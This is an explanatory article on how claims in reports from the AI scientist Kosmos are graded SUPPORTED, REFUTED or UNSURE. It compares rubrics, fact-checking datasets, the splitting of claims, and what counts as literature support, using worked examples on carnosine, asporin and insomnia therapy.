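# Grading the claims of AI scientists as SUPPORTED, REFUTED or UNSURE

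## How an AI scientist's report is graded, and where the three labels come from

An AI scientist is a system, with large language models at its core, that searches the scientific literature, analyses data and writes up findings with little human direction. Its report contains many claims, such as that a protein declines with age, that two metabolites rise together, or that an earlier paper showed a particular result. Some of these claims will be wrong, and they are written as fluently as the correct ones.

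One way to grade an AI scientist's *report*, the document it writes at the end of a run, is to break it into single assertions and have people mark each as SUPPORTED, REFUTED or UNSURE. Each assertion is a *claim*, and its mark is a *label*. The *grader* is the person or language model that assigns the label. A *rubric* gives the grader written instructions on what to check and what each label means. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) set out this scheme in *Kosmos*, the technical report on the AI scientist of that name from the San Francisco company Edison Scientific.

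### What goes into Kosmos and what comes out

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective. In one of the runs that Edison published, the dataset held measurements of small molecules in mouse brains, and the objective was to find the metabolic changes that might explain why a torpor-like drop in body temperature protects the brain from injury. Kosmos then works in cycles for up to 12 hours, starting up to ten tasks in each cycle. A data analysis agent does some of the tasks by writing and running code in notebooks, and a literature search agent does the others. Summaries of the results go into a shared store, which the developers call a world model, and Kosmos uses it to choose the next tasks. In an average run, Kosmos completes 166 data analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks, writing about 42,000 lines of code and reading about 1,500 papers. Earlier systems were narrower.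 By Mitchener and colleagues' account, Sakana's AI Scientist worked only on machine learning, and Google's AI co-scientist proposed hypotheses but did not analyse experiments.

At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a notebook or a paper. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) emphasize this in *Kosmos*, the company's announcement, because a reader can trace any conclusion back to the code or passage behind it. The citations help a reader check a claim, but they don't establish that it is correct, since code can run without an error and still compute the wrong thing, and a real paper can fail to show what a sentence attributes to it. Rodriques and Hinks also warn that Kosmos "often goes down rabbit holes" and pursues statistically significant findings of no scientific interest.

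Somebody has to check the claims in the report. An average discovery narrative (the write-up of one finding) contains 25 claims, which rest on eight or nine agent runs. A single run of the system produces three or four narratives, so there are at least 75 to 100 claims to check. Mitchener and colleagues wrote that no automated method could reliably determine whether a claim was accurate, novel and significant, and they listed the time people spend checking claims among the system's limitations.

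Edison Scientific has since rebuilt Kosmos as a persistent code-writing agent that talks with the user during the research. The grades below are for the November 2025 version.

### The grading, step by step

The Kosmos team took 102 claims from three reports that they considered representative. They sorted the claims into those that came from an analysis of the dataset, those that came from the published literature, and those that were interpretations combining results. A claim's category determined which rubric applied.

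- Under the data analysis rubric, the grader tries to reproduce the claim with an independent analysis of the same dataset.
- Under the literature rubric, the grader searches published papers and decides whether they bear the claim out.
- Under the interpretation rubric, the grader does no analysis and decides whether the claim is a reasonable inference from the report, taking a short summary of the results as correct.

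The graders were scientists with relevant expertise. Each received the dataset, a random sample of claims, and a PDF of the discovery narrative. They were instructed to read the PDF for context but not to follow its hyperlinked citations or use them as evidence. According to the paper, they had no access to Kosmos's own code or to the papers Kosmos cited for the claims.

Hiding that material is probably the best feature of the design. A grader with the notebook open will tend to check the notebook, and may accept a choice they would never have made themselves. Without it, the grader has to reach the result independently, so a match is stronger evidence for the claim. The drawback mostly affects literature claims, because a grader who fails to find the one obscure paper that Kosmos found may mark down a sound claim.

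The grader chose a label for every claim and wrote an explanation. The grader also had to provide their own notebook for a data analysis claim and cite specific papers for a literature claim. The team then reviewed the UNSURE answers, reworded some of the claims to make them clearer, and sent those back for a definite verdict.

The paper does not make it entirely clear who the graders were. The abstract calls them "independent scientists". The statement of contributions lists ten co-authors who "provided scientific evaluation of Kosmos output", one of them a supervisor of the project at Edison, but that phrase may well refer to a separate exercise in the paper, in which academic collaborators estimated how many months of work a run had saved them.

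Graders found 79.4% of the claims supported. Mitchener and colleagues report the result as percentages, but only one set of whole numbers fits all four percentages and adds up to 102:

| Type of claim | Claims graded | Supported | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

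Interpretations make up under a fifth of the sample but 8 of the 21 claims that failed. Mitchener and colleagues think this is probably because Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and they add that evaluators found its claims too strong in general. In the announcement, Rodriques and Hinks write that 79.4% of Kosmos's "conclusions" are accurate. That wording is unfortunate, because many readers will take "conclusions" to mean interpretations, and only 57.9% of those were accurate. How reliable percentages from a sample of this size are is a separate question.

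### Reanalysing the data

More than half of the claims fell under the data analysis rubric. The grader starts from the dataset and the wording of the claim, does the analysis in Python, and compares the results with the claim. The numbers need not match exactly, but the grader must judge whether the claim's central idea holds up. This is sensible because two competent analysts will often transform the data differently or pick a different test. Requiring identical numbers would mostly measure whether the grader had guessed Kosmos's settings.

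Published examples of all three verdicts come from the mouse-brain run. In one claim, Kosmos reported that the correlation between betaine and carnosine, two small molecules in brain tissue, dropped from 0.910 to 0.744 and lost significance once the analysis controlled for a third molecule. The grader reproduced the coefficients and p-values exactly and marked the claim SUPPORTED.

The other claim was that, in the mice kept at normal temperature, carnosine had a very strong and significant negative correlation with the proportion of certain membrane lipids rich in polyunsaturated fat. The grader found a slight negative correlation with a p-value of about 0.3, and thought Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the animals. The verdict was REFUTED. A reader can't detect an error like this from the report's text, and would have had to check the data handling in the notebook line by line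 to catch it.

The REFUTED verdict is somewhat at odds with the rubric, which lists "unclear/insignificant" results among the reasons for choosing UNSURE. A p-value of 0.3 would seem to qualify, so another grader who followed the rubric literally could have chosen UNSURE. REFUTED is still the better choice, because Kosmos had claimed a strong and significant correlation that the data did not show.

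The instructions for this run also told graders, incorrectly, that the normal-temperature group had six mice. The number is five in both the paper and the data description that Kosmos received. The error may have had no effect, since graders had the data file and could presumably count the animals. But the refuted claim was about this group, and with only five or six animals, one misplaced value can create or remove a correlation.

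Grading is slow. Elsewhere in the paper, Mitchener and colleagues assume that a human expert needs two hours for one notebook of data analysis. If grading a claim takes about as long, the 55 data analysis claims alone would take about 110 hours.

Reanalysis establishes that a result is in the data, but not that it is remarkable. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) tested Kosmos's hypotheses on three problems in radiation biology. In one, Kosmos had proposed that the activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns after treatment. In data on 248 patients, a higher score did go with more recurrence, with a hazard ratio of 2.46 and a p-value of 0.007. A grader who stopped there could reasonably have written SUPPORTED. But when Nusrat and Nusrat built 5,000 signatures from 12 random genes each, about 37% of them had an effect at least as large. On another measure, how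 well the score ranks patients by risk, Kosmos's signature did better than roughly 98% of the random ones. Nusrat and Nusrat classed the result as ambiguous.

Nusrat and Nusrat counted one of the other two hypotheses as well supported and one as false. The false one linked the activity of five DNA repair genes to a cell's later response to radiation. Across four cell lines, the correlation was weak and in the wrong direction, and three quarters of random gene sets did as well or better. They call this hypothesis "refuted", but with four data points, UNSURE would also have been a fair label under the Kosmos rubric.

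### Labels from fact-checking

The three-way choice is older than AI scientists and comes from research on automated fact-checking, which aimed to train and test programs that compare a sentence with a body of text.

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset of 185,445 claims labelled SUPPORTED, REFUTED or NOTENOUGHINFO. Annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered many of them, for instance by negating them or swapping one person or place for another. Other annotators checked the claims against Wikipedia and were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each. They had to record the sentences that justified a label of SUPPORTED or REFUTED. NOTENOUGHINFO was for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could settle.

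The best-known example from Thorne and colleagues is the claim "Shakira is Canadian". They told annotators to label it NOTENOUGHINFO, although Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer and most people would call the claim refuted. The reason was that a person can hold two citizenships, and annotators were not supposed to rely on their own knowledge of the world. A sentence reporting that Canada had denied her citizenship would have been enough for REFUTED. The label described the relation between a claim and a fixed body of text, regardless of how confident the annotator was about Shakira.

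Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, applied the scheme to science with SciFact, a dataset of 1,409 claims and 5,183 research abstracts. The claims came from sentences in which one paper cites another. Such sentences are usually right about the paper they cite, so an expert wrote negated versions to get claims that an abstract would refute. The labels were SUPPORTS, REFUTES and NOINFO, and each applied to one claim paired with one abstract. Wadden and colleagues chose not to label a claim true or false overall because they thought that would take a systematic review by a team of experts. Their trial on COVID-19 showed how evidence can conflict. For the claim that the drug combination lopinavir/ritonavir had worked well against coronavirus, their program found one passage in favour and another reporting that the treatment had failed. A later version, SciFact-Open, required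 programs to look for evidence in the wider literature, according to *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026).

*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) used the grading scheme most similar to that of Kosmos, and five of its nine authors also appear on the Kosmos paper. It introduced PaperQA2, a literature search agent from FutureHouse, the non-profit that later spun out Edison Scientific. The Kosmos paper cites this work for its own literature search agent. Four expert researchers graded statements from PaperQA2's encyclopedia articles about human genes, mixed with statements from Wikipedia, without knowing which was which. They graded each statement as cited and supported, cited and unsupported, or missing a citation. Of the cited statements, 86.1% of PaperQA2's and 71.2% of Wikipedia's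 were supported.

Graders were to judge only whether a statement was correct *as cited*, so a true and specific statement counted as unsupported if its source did not contain it. "Unsupported" was therefore much milder than "refuted". Skarlinski and colleagues re-examined PaperQA2's 23 unsupported statements and found that 12 involved faulty reasoning, 10 had attribution problems, and one was trivial. In the attribution cases, the information was probably right but the citation was missing at that spot or too broad. For a separate task, finding contradictions between papers, the team used a graded scale with "lack of evidence" at its midpoint. This is the same idea as NOTENOUGHINFO, but they did not use it to grade the articles.

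### What changed with machine-made research

In FEVER and SciFact, people wrote claims to fit an existing body of text, so whoever negated a sentence had a good idea which label the result should get. Claims from Kosmos are not written to fit existing text, and the way to check one depends on the kind of claim, so the same set of labels needed three rubrics. If a claim reports something new, no paper can confirm it, and the grader has to check the data. If it is an interpretation, there may be no text or number to compare it with, and the grader has to judge the argument.

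The grading of literature claims also changed, though less visibly. A SciFact annotator compared a claim with one abstract, and a PaperQA2 grader compared it with the sources in the citation. A Kosmos grader, working alone, has to judge whether *the literature* supports the claim, an overall verdict that Wadden and colleagues had left to teams of experts.

The remaining label's name also changed, from NOTENOUGHINFO or NOINFO, which describe the evidence, to UNSURE, which describes the grader. Under the data analysis rubric, UNSURE also covers graders who don't know how to do the analysis.

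Nobody has standardized the labels since. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) has a language model choose between SUPPORT, REFUTE and UNCERTAIN, and its prompt assigns REFUTE to claims with no known experimental backing. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) uses CONTRADICTED and NOT SUPPORTED as separate labels, and has no label for an uncertain grader. A plausible claim that no one has tested could therefore get different labels under different schemes. A FEVER annotator who found nothing on it in Wikipedia would have chosen NOTENOUGHINFO, while the prompt in the first 2026 paper points to REFUTE. Under the Kosmos literature rubric, a grader could defend either REFUTED or UNSURE.

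## What counts as one claim

Every label in the Kosmos scheme applies to one claim, so the results depend on how the report is divided into claims. Mitchener and colleagues don't explain how they divided it. They told graders only that they had tried to make each claim possible to evaluate individually. The published examples each get one label, but they vary a lot in size. One is five words long and reports a single effect of certain peptides on signalling proteins. Another is 35 words long and proposes that a shift in membrane lipids is an adaptation to cold, that it could help preserve the membrane, and that it could supply raw material for protective molecules.

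### What makes a claim gradable

A gradable claim asserts something checkable, makes sense on its own, and is small enough for one label to fit.

Under a usable test from *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), a claim is checkable if a third party could decide yes or no without guessing. A sentence that calls something "better", "strong" or "comparable" fails unless it also gives a measurable criterion. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studies fact-checking of the long research reports that AI systems compile from published sources. It excludes headings, research questions, plans, opinions, and speculation about what a result might lead to.

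Excluding speculation from an AI scientist's claims would leave out interpretations like the lipid claim above, which is speculative on any strict reading. Kosmos did worst on such interpretations. Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026), in *HERA*, use a broader definition that suits AI scientists better. HERA is an AI agent that measures quantum devices in a laboratory. The team counts as a claim any statement or choice that "a careful experimentalist could disagree with", including decisions about what to measure.

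It is hard to write a claim that can be checked on its own. Kosmos's claim about betaine and carnosine, which its grader reproduced exactly, doesn't specify a group of mice. It is almost certainly about the six cooled mice, because the reported correlation of 0.744 gives the claim's p-value of 0.149 with six animals and one controlled variable, and a summary that graders received for a related claim describes the two molecules as strongly coupled in the cooled mice. A grader who had only the sentence, without the PDF, might have pooled all 17 mice, got a different correlation, and marked a correct claim REFUTED.

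Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, argue that missing context matters only when adding it would change the verdict. In their example, John Smith expresses support for government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. "John Smith supports government regulations" is understandable alone, but a checker could find him opposing regulation of AI or healthcare and call the claim false. A sentence about "the court" that halted the Florida recount needs no more context, because only one court fits. To test a claim, they write a second version with as much context as possible, search for evidence on each version separately, and compare the verdicts. This test would probably have revealed the missing group in the betaine claim.

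There is no natural smallest claim. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits into one claim per state, and that the splitting can continue down to claims such as "California exists". In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT produced more claims than the humans in 48 of those. *FactReview* (2026), which describes an AI system for reviewing papers, splits a statement only where its parts require different evidence. This rule is sensible because a grader who can settle two parts with the same analysis gains little by labelling them separately.

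### The carnosine claim

A *compound claim* has several parts that could deserve different labels. In one of the published Kosmos examples, graded under the literature rubric, Kosmos claimed that carnosine has "specialized roles at the bilayer", the double layer of lipids that forms a cell's membrane. The roles were chelating (binding) transition metals and scavenging certain reactive molecules, other than aldehydes, that form when the fatty acid arachidonic acid oxidizes. The grader marked the claim REFUTED, but the explanation assesses its parts separately.

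- **Carnosine chelates transition metals.** The grader agreed that this is true.
- **It has a specialized role at the bilayer.** The grader thought this was unfair to say. Carnosine dissolves in water, so it probably works by keeping metals from getting into the membrane. It may sometimes be located nearby, but it can also protect soluble molecules such as proteins, which argues against a specialized role.
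- **It scavenges non-aldehyde species.** The grader found little support for this, and thought carnosine mattered mainly for scavenging aldehydes.

The grader then wondered whether they had read too much into the word "specialized", but decided it made no difference because the non-aldehyde part still lacked evidence. The REFUTED label therefore also covers a part of the sentence that the grader accepts. Anyone who sees only the label could discard a sound fact about carnosine.

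Splitting the sentence into parts can change what it claims, though. In Kosmos's sentence, carnosine chelates metals *at the bilayer*. Without the location, "Carnosine chelates transition metals" is a weaker claim and easier to support. If the location stays attached to both roles, the grader didn't fully accept any part of the sentence.

### Rules for mixed claims

Under the literature rubric, if any part of a claim is obviously wrong, the grader should mark the whole claim REFUTED. If some parts are supported and others are ambiguous or inconclusive, the grader may mark it SUPPORTED but should use their best judgement. The other two rubrics have no equivalent rule, although the data analysis rubric directs graders to the claim's central idea.

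The REFUTED verdict on the carnosine claim is stricter than this rule requires. The grader wrote that the bilayer part did "not seem fair" and that there did "not seem to be much" evidence for the non-aldehyde part. Both judgments are weaker than "obviously wrong", so another grader could have called both parts ambiguous and chosen SUPPORTED because of the chelation part. REFUTED is more useful, because the doubtful parts are what the sentence adds to a well-known fact.

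Huang and colleagues give graders less discretion. They label whole sentences SUPPORTED, INCONCLUSIVE or CONTRADICTORY. A sentence is CONTRADICTORY if any part of it is contradicted, and INCONCLUSIVE if no part is contradicted but at least one is inconclusive.

The claim "Drug A lowers blood pressure in rats, does so by blocking calcium channels, and protects the kidneys" is an invented example. The table shows the result of applying both rules to it, and the share of its parts that are supported.

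| What the literature shows | Kosmos literature rubric | DeepFact | Parts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts hold | SUPPORTED | SUPPORTED | 3 of 3 |
| Studies of the kidneys are inconclusive; the rest holds | SUPPORTED, if the grader chooses | INCONCLUSIVE | 2 of 3 |
| Only the effect on blood pressure is settled | SUPPORTED, if the grader chooses | INCONCLUSIVE | 1 of 3 |
| Drug A clearly damages the kidneys; the rest holds | REFUTED | CONTRADICTORY | 2 of 3 |

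The rules differ most when only the effect on blood pressure is settled, because a Kosmos grader could then approve a claim that is two-thirds unproven. When Huang and colleagues score fact-checking programs, they also merge INCONCLUSIVE and CONTRADICTORY into one "unsupported" class, so an unproven part counts the same as a false one.

Scoring a claim by the share of its parts that are supported avoids arguments about partial support. FActScore, a measure that *OpenFActScore* (2025) builds on, works this way. But it gives every fact equal weight, so the claim here scores two out of three whether the effect on the kidneys is an open question or a dangerous error.

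*SciLens* (2026) describes a program that checks scientific claims against evidence such as tables. The central parts of a claim, such as values, comparisons and rankings, determine its label. Background parts, such as a proposed mechanism, don't need proof as long as the evidence doesn't contradict them. This makes sense for a table of results, which can show that a method ranked first without showing why. It would suit an AI scientist's report less well, because the mechanism is often the discovery.

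### How the cut changes the score

Suppose every sentence in a report has three parts, each part is right 90% of the time, and errors are independent. Grading the parts separately gives a score of 90%. Grading whole sentences, and requiring every part to be right, gives about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), or 59% with five parts per sentence. Errors in a real report tend to cluster, because one misread paper can make a whole sentence wrong, so the score for three-part sentences would probably be between 73% and 90%.

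A lenient rule can instead raise the score. Suppose that 8% of parts are ambiguous and 2% are obviously wrong. A grader who always applies the leniency that the Kosmos rule permits would reject only sentences with an obviously wrong part, or the rare sentence whose three parts are all ambiguous, and would approve about 94%. The same report can therefore score 73%, 90% or 94%, depending on how claims are counted and graded.

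Real labels shift in the expected direction when claims are split. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims. Of the whole rumours, 48% were true, 20% false and 31% unverified. Of the sub-claims, 58% were true, 8% false and 34% unverified. The true share presumably rose and the false share fell because many false rumours contain some true parts. Differences in labelling may also have affected the results, since the labels for whole rumours came with an older dataset, while PhD students labelled the sub-claims from news articles.

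Gomez and colleagues graded the parts of each claim separately, so they didn't need a rule for mixed claims. A language model extracted 151 claims from HERA's notebooks and chat transcripts, and the team split them into 561 items, nearly four per claim. An expert scored each item 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong, and left out any that couldn't be verified. Each claim's grade was the average score of its items.

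In one session, HERA correctly identified how the graphene layers in a device were stacked, but wrongly concluded that the device had two regions with different densities of charge carriers. The error lowered the session's grade for its final verdicts, but the session still got credit for the stacking. If both conclusions had been in one sentence graded under the Kosmos literature rubric, the obvious error would have made the whole sentence REFUTED.

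The grading took 8 to 12 hours, or about a minute per item. The expert could work that fast because they knew the devices and did not have to repeat the experiments. The pace is not evidence of whether a second expert would give the same grades. Averaging also has the same weakness as FActScore, since a claim with three trivial items right and the decisive one wrong still gets 0.75.

### What a claim leaves unsaid

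Some claims have only one part but still don't fit one label, because they leave unstated whom or what they cover. *Faithful Reasoning over Scientific Claims*, by Tan, Tandon and colleagues, discusses the SciFact dataset's claim that the incidence of cervical cancer has increased over time. Incidence has risen in some countries and fallen in others, and the claim specifies no population, period or type of cervical cancer. A grader who chooses SUPPORTED or REFUTED has to assume those details, and the label doesn't record the assumptions.

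Even a small omission can change whether a claim is true. Huang and colleagues re-examined another SciFact claim, that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, which the dataset labels as supported. The study behind it compared 1,577 post-menopausal patients with 1,513 other women and found no convincing link for *common* variants of the gene. In the same study, a rare variant was associated with roughly double the odds of cancer, though the margin of error just included no effect, and other researchers treat such variants as a known risk. Huang and colleagues relabelled the claim as false.

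Claims that leave out dose or duration cause similar problems. A third SciFact claim is that ADHD medication does not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. It specifies the population but not how long people took the drugs, and newer studies that tracked cumulative exposure found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

Kosmos's five-word claim about peptides doesn't specify a species, tissue or dose. The grader marked it SUPPORTED because experiments in breast cancer and heart tissue had shown the effect. That grade is fair if the claim means "in at least some tissues", but a reader could easily take it as a general rule.

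The extractor can fix this by adding the missing conditions from the report to the claim. Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction program puts inferred context in brackets, so that a grader can see which words came from the source. But *Molecular Facts* (2024) found that between 1.7% and 9.6% of such rewrites added more than they should. A grader might then mark a claim REFUTED because of the added words rather than the original claim.

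Extraction can also remove hedges. Huang and colleagues did this deliberately to create false claims for testing graders. One report described perseverance as *among the factors* associated with language learners' listening scores, alongside motivation and age, and they changed this to the *primary* factor. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) warns that chatbots may drop such qualifiers when they summarize studies. If the model extracting claims does the same, the grader ends up refuting a sentence that the AI scientist never wrote.

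*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) instructs its extraction model to keep vague text equally vague or leave it out. A claim that stays vague is faithful to the source but hard to check. If vague text is left out, the final score covers only the report's clearest sentences, which is a less obvious problem. The Kosmos team clarified unclear claims only after a grader had answered UNSURE, so they would not have clarified a claim if the grader had guessed at its meaning and answered SUPPORTED or REFUTED.

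### Whole sentences or parts

Huang and colleagues keep every sentence as written and give the checker the full report as context, because they think imperfect splitting would add noise. This worry is justified, because programs can drop entities when they split a sentence, and a language model asked to repair compound claims can create new ones (*CREDENCE*, 2026).

Splitting a sentence can also lose the link between its parts. If "A fell because B rose" becomes "A fell" and "B rose", nobody checks the causal claim. *VeriTrail* (2025) shows how to avoid this by making the link a separate claim. It takes a sentence saying that a company acquired two startups as part of its expansion into healthcare, and splits it into one claim about the acquisitions and another about their purpose.

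Grading smaller claims also costs more. *ExpertQA* (2023) used whole sentences because having experts judge smaller claims would have been considerably more expensive. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims into their two to four facts multiplied the time and cost of automated checking by about two to four, and made almost no difference to GPT-4's performance.

The main argument for splitting a long claim is that people and programs can overlook a weak part of it. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a multi-part statement was not split, the model tended to call it supported on partial evidence. Human graders probably tend to do this too, especially under a rule that permits it.

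Some studies of automated fact-checking report gains from splitting claims, and others report losses (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024, *Decomposition Dilemmas*). Akhter and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Splitting helped their model when each sub-claim came with its own passage of evidence, but when they repeated all the evidence after every sub-claim, splitting did not help and often made the results worse. A careful literature grader is closer to the first case, because they look for evidence on each part anyway.

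The best approach is probably to show graders the original sentence from an AI scientist's report and let them label each part that needs its own evidence. The team could then apply both a strict and a lenient rule to the labels and publish both scores. This would have added almost no work for the carnosine claim, because the grader had already judged the parts separately and gave a single answer only because the form required one.

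## What it means for the literature to support a claim

The Kosmos literature rubric defines SUPPORTED as "This claim is supported by the literature." This definition is circular, so graders have to decide for themselves how many papers are enough, which kinds of paper count, and how closely a study has to match the claim. One grader might accept a single experiment on cultured cells, while another might require several studies in patients.

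Other parts of the paper imply different standards. Mitchener and colleagues write in their results that graders chose SUPPORTED if they could find support for the statement in the literature, a standard that one paper would satisfy. Under the rubric, graders decide whether "the literature" supports the claim, which sounds more like a judgement on all the relevant studies. The abstract describes the claims that passed as "accurate", which is stronger than either.

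### Four things "supported" can mean

When someone describes a claim as supported by the literature, they could mean any of the following:

- **The cited paper reports it.** The finding is in the source that the AI scientist gave.
- **Some paper reports it.** A person who searches can find at least one study, still current, with the finding.
- **The evidence as a whole favours it.** Someone who weighed all the relevant studies would accept the claim.
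- **It is true.**

A cited paper that reports a finding is strictly enough to show that some paper does, but a searcher wants a paper that still stands, and the cited one can be out of date. Cochrane reviews, for example, pool the studies on a medical question. According to *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Cochrane re-examines the literature every two years and updates its conclusions, though most change little. An AI scientist could accurately report an old version of a review whose current version has a different conclusion.

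A single study can also point one way and the wider evidence another. Asporin is a protein that connective tissue cells release. Maris, Blomme and colleagues (2015), in *Asporin Is a Fibroblast-Derived TGF-β1 Inhibitor and a Tumor Suppressor*, measured it in tumours from 60 breast cancer patients with about ten years of follow-up, and found that low levels went with a bad outcome. Gene activity data from 375 patients showed the same pattern. A grader who relied on this paper alone would accept that high asporin is a good sign in breast cancer, and would miss a 2016 study, *The dual role of asporin in breast cancer progression*, which found this only for low-grade tumours. Among patients with grade 3 tumours, the most aggressive kind, those with high asporin did worse. Recent reviews, such as *Proteoglycans in Breast Cancer* (2025) and *When the Matrix Warns* (2026), describe asporin as both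 helping and hindering tumours. Maris and colleagues had written that the clinical value of their result needed confirmation in a much larger group.

All the available evidence can favour a false claim. From the 1920s until 1956, biologists agreed that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and textbooks repeated the number. A grader in 1950 would have found plenty of support for it and no serious dissent. Then Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan counted 46 using a better method of preparing cells.

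A literature grader can establish, at most, where the evidence as a whole points, and even that is ambitious for one person. Elsewhere in their paper, Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a full article. At that rate, reading a dozen articles to weigh one claim takes three hours. Most SUPPORTED labels on literature claims therefore probably mean that the grader found at least one paper reporting the claim and noticed nothing serious against it.

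### The asporin peptide claim

Kosmos's claim that "ASPN-mimic peptides attenuate SMAD2/3 phosphorylation" also concerns asporin, whose gene symbol is ASPN. The peptides are short chains of amino acids that imitate part of asporin. SMAD2 and SMAD3 are proteins that pass on a signal inside the cell from the growth factor TGF-β1. The cell activates them by attaching phosphate groups, so the claim is that the peptides weaken this signal.

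The grader explained the SUPPORTED grade by referring to "multiple experimental models in both breast cancer and cardiac tissue contexts", and gave two references. Both are the same DOI (a paper's permanent identifier), once with "doi.org/" in front, and lead to the 2015 paper by Maris and colleagues.

That paper does report the effect. Maris and colleagues mixed a synthetic fragment of asporin, amino acids 159 to 205, with TGF-β1 for an hour, then added the mixture to human breast cancer cells for 15 minutes. TGF-β1 alone switched on SMAD2 efficiently, and the fragment inhibited this. The fragment also worked in a line of mouse breast cancer cells. It failed when they added it and TGF-β1 to the human cells without mixing them first. The team concluded that asporin binds directly to TGF-β1 and does not compete with it for its receptor.

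Several details of the claim and the grader's explanation go further than this. The claim refers to peptides in general, but the paper tested only one. The results describe only SMAD2, though this gap is small because the antibody listed in the methods was for SMAD2 and SMAD3 together. The claim also leaves out the hour of mixing, without which there was no effect. Maris and colleagues did not use heart tissue.

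The grader probably had a second paper in mind and pasted the wrong DOI. *Asporin, an extracellular matrix protein, is a beneficial regulator of cardiac remodeling* (2022) describes an "ASPN-mimic peptide", an unusual phrase that also appears in Kosmos's claim. In mice, the peptide prevented scarring of the heart under high pressure and reduced the damage from an interrupted blood supply. The abstract also reports that asporin itself weakens TGF-β signalling, but it does not report the peptide's effect on SMAD2 or SMAD3, so the abstract alone would not settle the claim for heart tissue. An earlier conference abstract, *Asporin* (2018), does not report that effect either. In that work, whole asporin lowered SMAD2 phosphorylation, but the peptide was only predicted to reduce TGF-β signalling.

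SUPPORTED is still a fair label under the Kosmos rubric, because one paper reports the effect in two cell lines. The grader's explanation is weaker than the label, because half of it concerns heart tissue, which the cited reference doesn't cover. A careful checker would have marked Kosmos down for writing the same sentence with the same citation.

### Matching the claim's scope

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* gives graders little freedom. It tested AI agents on questions from Cochrane reviews, and medical doctors compared single facts from the agents' answers with the review on the same question. A fact counted as SUPPORTED only if the review stated or unambiguously entailed it, "with no additional inference or assumptions required". It also had to match the review in scope, certainty, specificity, comparison group and time frame. A fact that overstated or overgeneralized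 the review's findings counted as CONTRADICTED, even if it got the general direction right.

Medical researchers have a standard way of describing scope called PICO, which stands for population (which patients), intervention (which treatment or exposure), comparison (the alternative, such as a placebo) and outcome (what the researchers measured). A grader can fill in the four parts for both the claim and the source, then look for differences.

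One of the Cochrane reviews behind the benchmark, from October 2025, covers cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia in people with cancer. It pooled 21 randomized trials with 2,431 participants. In an invented example, an AI scientist cites it to support the claim "Cognitive behavioural therapy improves sleep in people with cancer."

| | The claim | The review |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People with cancer | People with both cancer and insomnia, mostly women, and mostly survivors during or after treatment |
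| Intervention | Cognitive behavioural therapy | A version designed for insomnia, usually over 4 to 12 weeks |
| Comparison | None given | An inactive control |
| Outcome | Sleep | Insomnia severity as patients reported it, with less clear benefits on objective measures |
| Certainty | "Improves" | "May slightly reduce" severity, with mostly low or very low certainty |

In every row, the claim is broader or firmer than the review. Many graders would still mark it SUPPORTED under the Kosmos rubric, because the review found a benefit and the claim reports one. Under the stricter definition, it would count as CONTRADICTED. The review would support the claim that, in people with cancer and insomnia, this therapy may slightly reduce self-reported insomnia by the end of treatment, compared with an inactive control. A doctor could act on this clumsier wording without being misled about who benefits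 or how much.

In PICO terms, the asporin claim specifies neither a population nor a comparison. In the paper by Maris and colleagues, the population was breast cancer cells and the comparison was treatment with TGF-β1 alone. A strict grader could not grade the claim SUPPORTED based on that paper.

Applying the stricter definition still takes judgement, and careful doctors can reach different answers. One claim was that adding physical rehabilitation to the usual amount *may* provide added benefits after a stroke. The text the doctors compared it with reported that higher doses and intensities of therapy generally gave better movement in the later phases of recovery. One doctor chose SUPPORTED, reasoning that "may" was cautious enough. Another chose NOT SUPPORTED because the text did not describe adding therapy to usual care.

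The instructions also differ on what to do when the source is broader than the claim. The doctors checking whether an agent's answer covered the facts in a review were told to reject an answer that claimed an effect in two settings if the fact concerned only one. The language model that took over this task was prompted to accept a broader source. This second rule is better in most cases, because a finding that holds in two settings holds in each. The exception is averages, since a trial in adults of all ages can show a benefit overall without showing one in people over 80.

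Requiring evidence to match a claim in scope and certainty is well worth adopting for AI scientists. Requiring one source to entail the whole claim fits less well. The doctors had a single authoritative review for each question, but a Kosmos grader has the whole literature and may need one paper for the first half of a sentence and another for the second.

### A fresh search or a citation check

Kosmos attaches a source to every literature claim, but the Kosmos team had graders search the literature themselves instead of checking the cited source. A fresh search can show that a cited paper is disputed or outdated, which a grader who read only that paper would miss. It can also show that an AI scientist picked the one favourable study out of ten.

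Besides taking more time, this approach leaves the citations untested. If Kosmos cites an irrelevant paper for a claim that is well known to be true, the grader finds a better paper and chooses SUPPORTED. The 82.1% pass rate for literature claims therefore doesn't measure how often Kosmos's citations support its claims. Traceable citations are one of the system's main selling points, and a scientist who relies on them will want to know how often they are right.

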